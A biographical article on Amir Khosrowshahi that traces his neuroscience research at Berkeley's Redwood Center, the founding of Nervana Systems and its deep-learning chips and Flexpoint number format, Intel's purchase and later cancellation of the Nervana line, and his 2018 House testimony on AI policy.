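# Amir Khosrowshahi: from neuroscience to Nervana Systems and Intel

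## Education in mathematics, physics and neuroscience

Amir Khosrowshahi is a neuroscientist by training and a technology executive who worked on computer chips for artificial intelligence. In 2014, after studying at Harvard University and the University of California, Berkeley, Khosrowshahi co-founded Nervana Systems, which made software and chips for deep learning. Intel bought the company in 2016, and Khosrowshahi became vice president and chief technology officer of Intel's AI Products Group. In February 2018 Khosrowshahi testified on AI policy before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and by 2022 had returned to academic research, affiliated with Berkeley. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, is a different person.

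### Degrees

In his written *Testimony of Dr. Amir Khosrowshahi* (2018), Khosrowshahi describes a background in mathematics and physics from Harvard and in neuroscience and machine learning from Berkeley, but gives no degrees or years. A speaker biography from the 2016 supercomputing conference, SC16's *Amir Khosrowshahi*, lists a BA and an MA from Harvard and a PhD from Berkeley, but no fields. The PhD was in neuroscience, according to Naveen Rao, Nervana's chief executive and another of its founders, who told the conference organizer RE-WORK in 2016 that all three founders held doctorates in that field. It is unclear how mathematics and physics were divided between the two Harvard degrees.

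Web searches did not find Khosrowshahi's dissertation or any work from before the PhD. A library catalogue may well list the dissertation, but the public biographies do not give its title, year, adviser or subject. The best evidence of Khosrowshahi's research at Berkeley is a 2010 conference abstract from the university's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience.

### The Redwood Center

According to the Redwood Center's *History*, the center began as the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a private nonprofit that Jeff Hawkins founded in Menlo Park, California, in April 2002. Hawkins had earlier founded Palm, the maker of the PalmPilot handheld computer. The institute aimed to develop a theory of the thalamo-cortical system, which consists of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. In July 2005 Berkeley received the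 institute as a gift, and several of the institute's researchers moved there.

The Redwood Center treats the brain as a computing system that obeys mathematical and physical principles. *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring* (Bannai and Chuang, 2025) describes two ways of working there. One starts from data. Researchers record from many neurons, then look for a small number of patterns that account for most of the activity. The other starts from theory. Researchers ask what problem a brain region has to solve, work out what a good solution would look like, and check whether real neurons resemble it. One model from the center assumes that an animal's internal map should reuse familiar parts and waste few resources. With those assumptions, it accounts for two kinds of cell that experimenters had already found, one that fires at particular places and one that marks out space in a grid.

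This is computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical models of how neurons represent and process information. The Redwood Center says its members typically have backgrounds in computer science, physics and mathematics as well as neuroscience, so a Harvard graduate in mathematics and physics was a fairly ordinary recruit. The center lists Khosrowshahi among its alumni, without dates or a role. In February 2017, after the sale of Nervana, Khosrowshahi was at Intel and gave a seminar at the center on the company's processor, *Building a platform for machine intelligence* (2017).

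### The 2010 study of brain recordings

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, along with slower voltage waves that many cells produce together. Researchers traditionally separate the spikes by spike sorting, in which software groups pulses of similar shape and a person often corrects the groups by hand. NERSC's *Unsupervised Learning in Neuroscience*, a page from a US supercomputing center, points out that hand correction cannot keep up as recordings grow, and recommends methods that find structure without human help, such as sparse coding.

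Khosrowshahi, Baker, Herikstad and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the statistical structure of large-scale neural recordings using a sparse coding model*, applied the method to the visual cortex of an anesthetized cat that was viewing natural movies. Their probe had 54 contacts along a single shank and reached through every layer of the cortex. Each moment of the recording was therefore a list of 54 voltages, x(t). The model rebuilds that list from a stock of short waveforms, or kernels:

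x(t) ≈ Σᵢ Σₛ aᵢ(s) φᵢ(t − s)

Here φᵢ is the i-th kernel, a brief pattern across all 54 contacts, and aᵢ(s) is the strength with which that kernel starts at time s. "Sparse" means that nearly all of these strengths should be zero. If one neuron fires twice in 20 milliseconds, a good description needs two nonzero strengths, one for each firing. A common way to enforce sparsity is to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the |aᵢ(s)|, so every kernel used adds to the penalty.

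The program learns the kernels from the data. It takes a random batch, finds the best sparse strengths for the current kernels, adjusts the kernels to reduce the remaining error, and repeats with a new batch. The group ran the search for strengths in parallel, and its speed grew in proportion to the number of processes.

They fitted the model separately to fast and slow signals. In the fast band, from 500 hertz to 10 kilohertz, some of the learned kernels closely matched the spike shapes found by a conventional spike-sorting program, although the model had no built-in description of a spike. This agreement is a good check on the method because the two procedures are quite different. In the slow band, below 150 hertz, the kernels recovered the main frequencies of the gamma rhythm, a fast brain oscillation that was prominent in this recording. Khosrowshahi and colleagues suggested treating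 the kernels as "virtual units", which researchers could compare with the movie on the screen as they do single neurons. They acknowledged that the biological origin of some kernels was unknown. The slow and fast data both came from a single insertion of the probe, so the results demonstrate a method but are too limited to establish how visual cortex works in general.

Khosrowshahi, listed at the Redwood Center, was first author of the 2010 abstract, and the center's director, Bruno Olshausen, was last author. The head of the laboratory is usually listed last in this field, but the abstract does not list an adviser or identify Khosrowshahi as a student. Olshausen's list of *Publications* has no joint paper with Khosrowshahi until 2022, when they co-authored another sparse-coding study. The 2010 work may never have become a full paper.

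### Neural networks, training and inference

The companies and chips of Khosrowshahi's later career depend on a different kind of model, the neural network, though the arithmetic is related. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, or weights, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, very often "if the total is negative, output zero". The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

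Suppose a layer has two units and three inputs, 2, 1 and 3. The first unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and the second has weights 1, 0.5 and −1.

- First unit: (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 3, so the output is 3.
- Second unit: (1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 3) = −0.5, so the output is 0.

That took six multiplications, four additions and two checks for a negative number. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the same layer needs 1,000,000 multiplications, 999,000 additions and 1,000 checks. Multiplication and addition make up 99.95% of the work, so a chip that does little else but does it very fast can run a neural network well.

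Training sets the weights by adjusting them on example data. Suppose the first unit should have output 2 instead of 3. Its error is 1, and its squared error is also 1. Calculus shows that the squared error grows with each weight at a rate of twice the error times that weight's input, which is 4, 2 and 6 for the three weights. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.46, −1.02 and 0.94, and the unit outputs 2.72, which is closer to 2. In a deep network, backpropagation calculates the same kind of correction for every weight, working backward layer by layer from the output.

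Training takes a lot of computation because it repeats the same calculations for every example. The backward calculation takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward one, so a single layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs about three million multiplications per example. A million examples require about three trillion, and training usually involves many layers and more than one pass through the data. Inference, running the trained network on new data, needs only the forward calculation.

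All this computation makes it possible to handle tasks for which nobody can write down the rules. Intel's policy paper, which Khosrowshahi attached to the testimony, gives the example of telling a cat from a dog, which people do easily but struggle to explain. Rao told RE-WORK that simple statistical methods work well on small datasets but stop improving as the data grows, while deep networks have the capacity to keep learning.

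The standard hardware for this work is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same calculation for many pixels at once. The units in a network layer also do the same kind of calculation and don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute all 1,000 sums in a 1,000-unit layer at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that are good at long chains of varied instructions, and it computes such a layer far more slowly.

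### What brain research and deep learning share

The unit in a neural network is a simplified neuron. Its weights stand for synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, and in both, learning consists largely of changing the strength of connections. The two fields also share a method of choosing a flexible model, feeding it random batches of data, and adjusting its parameters to reduce an error, as the 2010 poster illustrates. Someone who had fitted kernels to cat recordings on many processors already knew the basic routine of training a network and had faced the problem of making it run fast.

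In 1996 Olshausen and David Field fitted a sparse-coding model to photographs of natural scenes. The patterns it learned resembled those that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to, which are short edges at particular positions and angles. It is one of the best-known cases of a model that learned only from images and came to resemble part of the brain.

Arjun Bansal, Nervana's third founder, called an education in neuroscience and computer science the perfect background for contributing to deep learning in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2017). He was speaking after Nervana's successful sale, and many of the people who built deep learning came to it from computer science alone.

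The brain differs greatly from artificial neural networks. Ordinary network units add their inputs, but Bannai and Chuang say there is substantial evidence that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can also multiply them. A cell that multiplies two inputs responds only when both are active, since inputs of 0 and 3 give 0 when multiplied but 3 when added. Real neurons also communicate in spikes whose timing can carry information, while most artificial units pass along plain numbers. Neuroscientists have not agreed on whether the brain does anything like backpropagation.

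AI systems and animals also differ in how much energy they use. Bannai and Chuang cite an International Energy Agency estimate that one text query to an AI model uses about two watt-hours, a tenth of what it takes to charge a smartphone. A jumping spider, which has a complex visual system and stalks its prey, lives on roughly one fly a day. The comparison is loose because the spider and the model do different tasks, but it helps explain why some engineers look to biology for hardware ideas. Olshausen is cautious about this, arguing that machines and animals face different problems and that engineers who borrow from the brain should recognize this from the start.

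Neuroscientists and machine learning companies also want different things from their models. In 2010, Khosrowshahi and his colleagues treated the learned kernels as their result because the kernels might reveal something about the cortex. A company that trains a network to read medical scans mostly cares whether the answers are right, and may never find out what an individual weight does.

Rao recalled that he, Khosrowshahi and Bansal were at Qualcomm Research, part of the mobile-chip company Qualcomm, studying neuromorphic computing, the design of computers modeled on the brain. They came to believe that deep learning was the future and that existing computers were badly suited to training deep networks, so they founded Nervana to build better computers.

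## Nervana Systems and its chips, before and after the sale to Intel

The three founders set up Nervana Systems in San Diego in 2014. Rao became chief executive, Khosrowshahi chief technology officer and Bansal vice president for algorithms. Rao already knew how to make chips. The Allen Institute, which he advises, says in its profile *Naveen Rao* that he worked for a decade as a computer architect at Sun Microsystems and other companies before doing a doctorate at Brown University. Bansal also studied at Brown and told the Carney Institute for Brain Science that he met one of the other founders, presumably Rao, at the university.

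The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson led Nervana's first investment round in August 2014, according to steve.blog (2016), the site of Steve Jurvetson, a partner at the firm who sat on Nervana's board. Another firm, Data Collective, led a second round in 2015. By August 2016 Nervana had raised $28 million, according to The Next Platform (2016), a trade publication on large-scale computing. Freeman reported in *Intel Buys San Diego Artificial Intelligence Company* that it had 48 employees at the time.

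Nervana had little money for a chip company. The usual estimate for bringing a new processor to market was around $50 million. Rao told The Next Platform that a company could build a first chip, even a complex one, for about $15 million, and that costs rose mainly when it wanted high volumes and many uses. At Rao's estimate, Nervana could afford one attempt but probably not a second.

The public record does not show which parts of the chip's design were Khosrowshahi's. Rao gave the interviews that contain most of the technical detail. Khosrowshahi gave talks, including *Processor architectures for deep learning* (2016) at a research workshop on efficient neural networks, and co-wrote a paper on the chip's number format.

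### neon and the Nervana Cloud

Nervana started with software, which it could sell while it designed the chip. Its library for building neural networks, neon, let a programmer describe the layers and then carried out the training. The company made the code public in 2015 and competed on speed. Jurvetson recalls that one engineer worked out how to change the undocumented internal software of Nvidia's GPUs, and that the modified GPUs ran deep learning faster than anything Facebook could find. For convolutions, in which a network slides a small filter across an image, neon also used a method named after the mathematician Shmuel Winograd. With a filter three numbers wide, the method computes two neighboring outputs with four multiplications instead of six, but it requires some extra additions.

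The Nervana Cloud, announced in February 2016, let businesses train and run networks on Nervana's own machines. SC16 described the whole company as a provider of "deep learning as a cloud service". The agricultural company Monsanto was a customer, and Pressman (2016), in *Why Intel Bought Artificial Intelligence Startup Nervana Systems*, mentions seismic data analysis as one use. Jurvetson writes that interest came mostly from medical imaging at first, and later from carmakers, after Tesla switched on its Autopilot driver-assistance feature.

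In 2016 Nervana's cloud ran on Titan X graphics cards from Nvidia, the company it hoped to beat. Rao planned to replace the cards with Nervana's own processor when it was ready. Customers reached the service through a software interface and would not need to know which hardware it ran on. The cloud also gave Nervana somewhere to use its chip before anyone else had agreed to buy it.

### What a deep-learning chip can leave out

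The planned processor, the Nervana Engine, was an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of job. DSIAC's *Nervana Engine Delivers Deep Learning at Ludicrous Speed!* (2018), a reprint of Nervana's own description, lists three features that GPU designers had optimized for video games: numeric precision, control logic and caches.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in case the program needs them again. The hardware has to predict which data to keep, because in most programs the next request depends on what has just happened, such as which way the player turns in a game. Deep learning is more predictable because, once the programmer has fixed the layers, software can list every step of the calculation, forward and backward, before it starts. Nervana therefore left out the caches and had the software schedule each movement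 of data. A designer can use the saved area and power for more multipliers.

Multipliers are only useful if data reaches them in time, and getting it there is often the harder problem. Rao told The Next Platform that the chip could perform 55 trillion operations a second and that its links to other chips had a combined capacity of 2.4 trillion bits a second. At full speed, the chip would process one example through a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, about two million operations, in 0.036 microseconds (millionths of a second). Sending the million weights to a second chip, at 16 bits each, would take 6.7 microseconds, more than 180 times as long.

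The usual remedy is to process many examples together, so that each weight is used many times once it arrives. Here, a batch of about 180 examples would keep the multipliers busy throughout the transfer. With a smaller batch, they would be idle part of the time. Shorter numbers also help, since 32-bit weights would take twice as long to send as 16-bit ones.

Nervana also shortened the route data took between chips. On a GPU, Rao said, data bound for another chip had to pass through several levels of memory, and each step added delay. Nervana's chips would send a piece of a matrix directly from one chip's on-chip memory to another's, and a program could treat a group of them as one large chip. Each chip would also have 32 gigabytes of stacked memory.

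Rao expected the chip to be five to six times as fast as Pascal, then Nvidia's newest GPU design. That ratio compares the 55 trillion operations a second expected of Nervana's chip with Pascal's 10 to 11 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. But Nervana's chip would store numbers in 16 bits, and Rao acknowledged that Pascal reached about 20 trillion in its 16-bit mode, so a fairer ratio is a little under three. Nervana did not yet have a finished chip and expected the first in early 2017. The Next Platform also pointed out that customers had put years of work into CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and that a new chip had to be good enough to make them leave it.

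### Flexpoint

The Nervana Engine had no floating-point hardware. A 32-bit floating-point number has its own 8-bit exponent, which sets its scale, much as the power of ten does in scientific notation. This lets a program mix very large and very small numbers, but every multiplier needs circuits for exponents. Nervana's alternative, Flexpoint, uses one exponent for a whole block of numbers.

Köster, Webb and colleagues published the details in *Flexpoint* (2017), after the sale to Intel. All three founders are among the 14 authors. The last ten names are in alphabetical order, so Khosrowshahi's place among them doesn't show how much he contributed.

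The version they tested stores each value as a 16-bit whole number and adds a 5-bit exponent for the block, which is typically something like all the weights of a layer. Suppose a block contains 2.5, 0.75 and −0.031, and the shared exponent sets a step of 1/4096. The chip stores each value as a count of steps:

- 2.5 becomes 10,240, exactly.
- 0.75 becomes 3,072, exactly.
- −0.031 becomes −127, which converts back to about −0.031006.

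To multiply 2.5 by 0.75, the chip represents them as 10,240 and 3,072 steps of 1/4096 and multiplies those whole numbers to get 31,457,280. Each step in the result is 1/4096 × 1/4096, so the result represents 1.875. The chip handles the exponent once for the block and otherwise does whole-number arithmetic, which needs smaller and simpler circuits.

A million values take 32,000,000 bits (4 megabytes) in 32-bit floating point and 16,000,005 bits (just over 2 megabytes) in Flexpoint. Flexpoint saves no memory over ordinary 16-bit floating point, which needs 16,000,000 bits, but it is more precise. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five of its bits for its own exponent, while Flexpoint uses all 16 for the value.

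The weakness is that every number in the block must use the same step size. With a step of 1/4096, a value of 0.0001 rounds to zero and 8 is too large to store. Köster and colleagues examined the weights, outputs and weight updates of a 110-layer network and found that 16 bits covered most of the values in any one block.

The chip also has to choose the step before it does the calculation. If it waited for the results, it would have to hold them at high precision and would lose much of the saving. An algorithm called Autoflex therefore predicts the range needed. It takes the largest value in a block over the last 16 rounds of training, adds three standard deviations and a small constant, and doubles the total. It then picks the smallest range, always a power of two, that covers the result. In the example, as the largest value climbed toward 4, Autoflex would change the step from 1/4096 to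 1/2048. The block could then hold values up to 16, with half the precision. An earlier shared-exponent format adjusted only after numbers overflowed, which Köster and colleagues say could wreck the training.

The researchers trained three networks. Two were image classifiers, AlexNet on the large ImageNet collection of photographs and a 110-layer ResNet on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 set. The third was a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images, here of bedrooms, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Flexpoint closely matched 32-bit floating point on all three with the same settings. Ordinary 16-bit floating point did clearly worse, and the bedroom pictures it produced had more oversaturated patches.

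The match with 32-bit training is good evidence that the format is accurate enough, at least for networks of that period. The comparison with 16-bit floating point is less fair, because the group deliberately made none of the adjustments that engineers normally make when training in that format, such as scaling up small corrections so that they don't round to zero. The experiments ran on Nvidia GPUs, with software that stored numbers in Flexpoint, converted them to 32-bit floating point for each calculation, and then converted the results back. The paper therefore tests accuracy but doesn't measure the speed or energy use of a Nervana chip.

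### The sale to Intel

Intel announced on August 9, 2016 that it had agreed to buy Nervana, but did not disclose the price. The technology site Recode first reported a price of more than $350 million, citing a source with knowledge of the deal, as Feldman (2016) noted in *Intel Buys Deep Learning Specialist Nervana to Boost AI Portfolio*. Recode later reported about $408 million, the figure most accounts have used since.

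Nervana had 48 employees, so those estimates come to between $7.3 million and $8.5 million per person. Jurvetson wrote that large companies were then paying $6 million to $10 million per engineer when they bought startups for their staff. The comparison is rough because not all of Nervana's employees were engineers, but Intel seems to have paid about the usual price for the staff and little more for the unfinished chip.

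The Information reported that Nvidia turned Nervana down before Intel bought it. Jurvetson says Intel's factories, the most advanced in the world at the time, made its offer hard to resist.

Intel's aims are fairly clear from *The Foundation of Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement by Diane Bryant, the head of its data center business. She wrote that Intel processors powered more than 97% of the servers used for machine learning, but that fewer than 10% of the world's servers did such work. The 97% presumably includes servers in which an Intel processor ran alongside Nvidia GPUs that did most of the training. Intel would use Nervana's software skills to improve Intel's mathematical library, and Nervana's chip skills to make two existing Intel product lines, Xeon and Xeon Phi, better at deep learning. Bryant did not promise that Intel would sell the Nervana Engine.

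In November 2016, Intel introduced a "Nervana platform" and set a goal of training deep-learning models up to 100 times faster than GPUs within three years.

### The AI Products Group

Rao then led the AI Products Group, the Intel division responsible for AI strategy and products. Its work included new chips for deep learning, as well as software to make Intel's ordinary processors run AI programs faster. Khosrowshahi was the group's chief technology officer, and Bansal led a software and research group. A chief technology officer usually sets technical direction and explains it to outsiders, and most of the evidence of Khosrowshahi's work in the role shows him explaining it.

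In the abstract for the February 2017 seminar at Berkeley, Khosrowshahi called the processor design novel and claimed it provided "an enabling increase in speed, scale, and efficiency", but he gave no figures. The processor was not on sale at the time, so listeners could not check the claim themselves. He also promised to describe Nervana's early machine-learning projects with universities and businesses.

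In October 2017 Intel announced the Nervana Neural Network Processor, or NNP. Rao called it "a historical point in the history of computation", as Fortune (2017) reported. Intel planned to sell data center machines containing several of the chips, and to rent access to others through its own cloud.

The first NNP, code-named Lake Crest, never became a commercial product. In May 2018 Intel (2018) described it as a prototype that drew less than 210 watts and that early partners already had. Intel planned to release the first commercial version, Spring Crest, in 2019 and expected it to have three to four times the training performance. Spring Crest would also support bfloat16, a 16-bit format that other companies were adopting. Each bfloat16 number has its own 8-bit exponent, so the format covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, with less precision, and needs no predictions like Autoflex's.

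Intel launched two commercial chips in November 2019, more than two and a half years after the date Nervana had originally given for its processor. The three years Intel had allowed for its hundredfold improvement had also passed. The NNP-T, for training, was Spring Crest renamed. It had 24 tensor processors and over 27 billion transistors, according to AnandTech's *Intel Whittles Down AI Portfolio, Folds Nervana in Favor of Habana*. The NNP-I, for inference, combined ordinary Intel processor cores with Nervana's computing units. Intel named Baidu and Facebook as customers whose needs had shaped the products, and a Facebook director praised the NNP-I in the press release.

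### Habana Labs and the end of the Nervana chips

On December 16, 2019, Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli maker of AI accelerators, for about $2 billion. Habana had a training chip, Gaudi, and an inference chip, Goya. Intel had demonstrated the Nervana processors only days earlier at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, DCD reported.

Intel ended the Nervana line on January 31, 2020. It stopped work on the NNP-T at once and would deliver the NNP-I only to customers it had already committed to. According to CRN's *Top Intel AI Exec Naveen Rao Departs After Nervana Pivot* (2020), Intel said that Habana offered a "unified, highly-programmable architecture for both inference and training". Intel's engineers could then work on one hardware design and one set of software.

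The reason is plausible but odd given Nervana's history. In 2016 Rao had promoted the Nervana Engine as a processor that did training and inference on the same units, which would save customers from buying two sets of machines. The line split into two quite different chips under Intel.

Outside analysts mostly attributed the decision to overlapping products and delays. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* pointed out that Intel had two teams designing very different chips for the same markets, so it was bound to drop one, and called the Nervana launch "much-delayed". Peter Rutten, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, said that Intel was already a few years behind and had no more time to lose.

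Overlap explains why Intel dropped one of the lines, but not why it kept Habana's. Karl Freund, the analyst who broke the news, attributed the decision to negative feedback on the second Nervana chip from Intel's own engineers and large customers. Freund had predicted the cancellation but was surprised by its speed. In CRN's *Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs*, he contrasted it with Xeon Phi, which Intel had kept developing for years despite feedback from outside. Intel published no head-to-head test of the Nervana and Habana chips with its decision, so it is hard to say how much of the problem was the design and how much was the delay.

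Rao announced his departure on February 26, 2020, less than a month after the cancellation, and left on March 10. His division had become the AI Platforms Group in a reorganization the previous fall. Gadi Singer, who had run Intel's inference products under Rao, took over. Intel reported $3.8 billion in AI-related revenue at about this time, but the total included sales of Xeon processors, so it is a poor measure of demand for Nervana's chips.

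Intel did not win the AI chip market with Habana's chips either. Gaudi fell short of modest sales targets, according to CRN's *How Intel’s AI Chip Strategy Is Coming Into Shape*, and in January 2026 an Intel vice president, Anil Nanduri, admitted that the company had not met the needs of customers training the most advanced models. Intel had also canceled two large GPUs, Rialto Bridge in 2023 and Falcon Shores in January 2025. At the time of the second cancellation, Nvidia held around 80% of the market for data center AI chips, according to Fortune (2025).

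According to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), Intel still sold Gaudi 3 in October 2026 but had turned to programmable GPUs for future products. The newest of these, the GPU D-series, is for inference. Intel specifies up to 480 gigabytes of memory and 1.3 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are half as long as Flexpoint's. In mid-October, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* (Martin, 2026) described the D-series as an upcoming product.

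## Testimony to Congress on AI policy in 2018

On February 14, 2018, while Intel's Neural Network Processor was still a prototype, Khosrowshahi testified before the House Subcommittee on Information Technology. The hearing was the first of three on AI planned by the chairman, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a degree in computer science. Hurd wanted to know what the United States had to do to remain the world leader in AI. The senior Democrat was Robin Kelly of Illinois. The hearing lasted about an hour and a half, according to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018).

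The other three witnesses were Charles Isbell, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech; Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's data center business; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. That nonprofit is separate from the Allen Institute Rao advises.

Khosrowshahi testified on behalf of Intel, listing its AI Products Group on the form where witnesses had to disclose any organization they represented. His prepared requests are therefore better evidence of Intel's positions than of his own opinions, though his answers to questions were less scripted.

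A résumé filed with the form gives details missing from the shorter biographies. Khosrowshahi received a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics and a master's in physics from Harvard in June 1993, and traded fixed-income derivatives at Goldman Sachs until 1999. The résumé lists nothing for the next seven years. He was a graduate student researcher at the Redwood Center from August 2006 to December 2011, so he worked on the 2010 study of cat recordings as a student. He received his PhD in computational neuroscience in 2011.

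### What Intel asked for

Intel's first request was for open data. Researchers need large datasets to train AI, and the federal government owns some of the most comprehensive ones, which taxpayers have already paid for. Khosrowshahi asked Congress to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which he said would make all nonsensitive government data freely available. When Hurd asked which datasets should come first, Khosrowshahi chose weather data, much of which was already public, because it involves no private information and academics could use it immediately.

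He also asked for more federal money for basic research, which trains graduate students as well as producing results. When Kelly asked for a figure, Khosrowshahi said he did not know the National Science Foundation's exact budget, but that going from $3 billion to $6 billion would be "hugely effective". He wanted some of the money to go to analog computing and other new kinds of hardware, a subject he later worked on. His priority for schools was computer science. Isbell agreed, but said there were too few teachers and that no realistic amount of money would produce enough in time.

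Khosrowshahi said that AI would displace some workers and that too little was known about which ones. Intel supported the AI JOBS Act, which would have the Labor Department study the question. In writing, he was fairly optimistic, noting that the car had ruined the carriage trade but created many new jobs. The example doesn't show whether the displaced workers got those jobs, or how long they waited for new work. In the *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), Etzioni said that the real question was speed, and that jobs seemed to be changing at an unprecedented rate.

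Finally, Khosrowshahi asked Congress to regulate AI with restraint. Most of these requests suited Intel's business, since more data, more researchers and fewer restrictions would increase demand for chips. Buck, from a rival chipmaker, also asked for research funding and open data. But Isbell and Etzioni, neither of whom worked for a chipmaker, wanted more research funding too.

Khosrowshahi's evidence for the benefits of AI was weaker than it sounded. He told the subcommittee that experienced doctors diagnose heart disease correctly three times out of four and less experienced ones half the time, while researchers using AI had succeeded nine times out of ten. In his written statement, he made the narrower claim that the researchers had used AI to distinguish pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, from cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. He took the result from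 Intel's website and did not give the number of patients or say whether the doctors and the software had judged the same cases.

His figures on child protection, which appear only in his written statement, also came from Intel's own pages. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had 25 analysts for more than 8 million tips, or over 320,000 tips each, and Intel's system reportedly cut the time to handle a report from 30 days to one or two. Intel was promoting the technology and the statement cites no outside evaluation, though the numbers may well be right.

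### What became of the two bills

The House passed the OPEN Government Data Act unanimously in 2017, before the hearing. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), the subcommittee's paper on the three hearings, urged the Senate to pass it too and cited Khosrowshahi and Buck in support. The act became law on January 14, 2019, as Title II of the *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019). It is impossible to tell whether the testimony affected the Senate.

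The law has delivered less than Khosrowshahi described. Agencies must inventory their data, and a public website, Data.gov, lists what is available. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) explains that the site is mainly a directory that sends users elsewhere for the data. Agencies can withhold data under Freedom of Information Act exemptions and have considerable discretion over what to list.

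On January 15, 2025, six years after enactment, the White House budget office released the guidance it had to give agencies on applying the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025). The law defines data as recorded information in any form, but the guidance covers only collections with a clear structure, such as tables and databases. This limits AI developers, because language models learn mostly from ordinary text.

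Representative Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, introduced the AI JOBS Act on January 18, 2018, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB4829* (2018). Soto reintroduced it in January 2019 with several co-sponsors, as the Office of Rep. Darren Soto (2019) announced. One was Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had attended the 2018 hearing. ProPublica lists further versions from 2022 and 2023.

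Khosrowshahi's point that too little was known has held up well, as members of Congress were still asking for much the same information years later. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026. In July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was pushing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

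### The written and spoken statements

In both statements, Khosrowshahi supported the same two bills and warned against regulation that would stifle AI. The main difference concerns explainability, the ability to say why an algorithm reached a given decision. In the written statement, he argued that AI should not exist in "black boxes", closed systems that give an answer without a reason. He was most concerned about criminal sentencing, insurance and hiring. He asked government to consider which uses require explainability, partly so that people could hold the right humans responsible for the results.

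He mentioned none of this in his spoken statement, in which he asked lawmakers to use "a light touch" and said that regulating AI too heavily would only disadvantage Americans.

Each witness had five minutes, and the full written statements went into the record anyway, so Khosrowshahi may have run short of time. But that doesn't explain why he added "light touch", a phrase that isn't in his written statement and that Etzioni praised a few minutes later. Anyone who only listened would have thought Intel wanted less regulation than it had asked for in writing.

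The white paper that Khosrowshahi attached, *Artificial Intelligence: The Public Policy Opportunity*, allows for a larger government role. In it, Intel wrote that "Oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI." The company supported comprehensive privacy laws and wanted organizations to be able to show regulators that they used AI responsibly. It also proposed ways to use sensitive data without collecting it in one place. For example, several hospitals could analyze their records jointly while each kept control of its own.

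Intel acknowledged that explainability might be hard to achieve. Some algorithms have hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, and it may be impossible to trace a result back to its cause. Publishing the program would not help much, since each parameter contributes only a little to the answer. A strict explainability requirement could therefore rule out deep learning for some uses or push developers toward simpler methods. Intel, which was building chips for deep learning, did not say which uses should have such a requirement.

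### Bias and transparency

Kelly worried about software that some judges used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high risk as white defendants. Khosrowshahi, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, replied that people are biased too and mostly cannot explain their own decisions. Etzioni made a similar argument, mentioning studies in which judges ruled more harshly when they were hungry.

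Comparing the software with people is reasonable, because a court that gives it up goes back to relying on judges alone. But a biased program can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it, not just in one judge's courtroom. A program is also easier to check, because an auditor with access can run thousands of past cases through it and compare the errors for different groups. So the comparison with people is a better argument for opening these systems to inspection than for leaving them alone.

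Isbell said an algorithm should be "inspectable", by which he meant that the data used to build it should be available and that it should be able to explain its decisions. People should know, for instance, if a medical system had learned to detect heart attacks mostly from data on men.

Etzioni thought requiring transparency by law would be a mistake. He asked the subcommittee to imagine a transparent diagnostic system that is 80% accurate and a less transparent one that is 99% accurate. Most people would want the second for their child.

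The choice is less clear if the 99% is an average. Suppose the second system is tested on 900 men and 100 women, and diagnoses all the men and 89 of the women correctly. It is 98.9% accurate overall but wrong about 11% of the women. A doctor who had information about the patients used to build and test the system would know about the problem, even if nobody could explain a single diagnosis. Etzioni's objection applies to requiring an explanation for every decision, not to Isbell's request for information about the data. Isbell's request raises a different problem, because the data may include private medical records or trade secrets.

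Hurd and Kelly sided with Isbell on governments' use of AI to make important decisions about people, recommending that the algorithms be "accountable and inspectable". They were closer to Khosrowshahi and Etzioni on regulation in general, and wanted agencies to check whether existing rules already covered a risk before writing new ones.

Another of Khosrowshahi's doubts about transparency was that giving people more information can make a whole system perform worse. He called this "very nonintuitive" and gave no example, but traffic is one. Suppose 60 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a side road, which takes half a minute times the number of drivers using it. If only 20 drivers know about the side road, their trip takes 10 minutes and the other 40 drivers' trip takes 30, for an average of about 23. If everyone knows, drivers keep switching until the side road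 also takes 30 minutes, and the average rises to 30.

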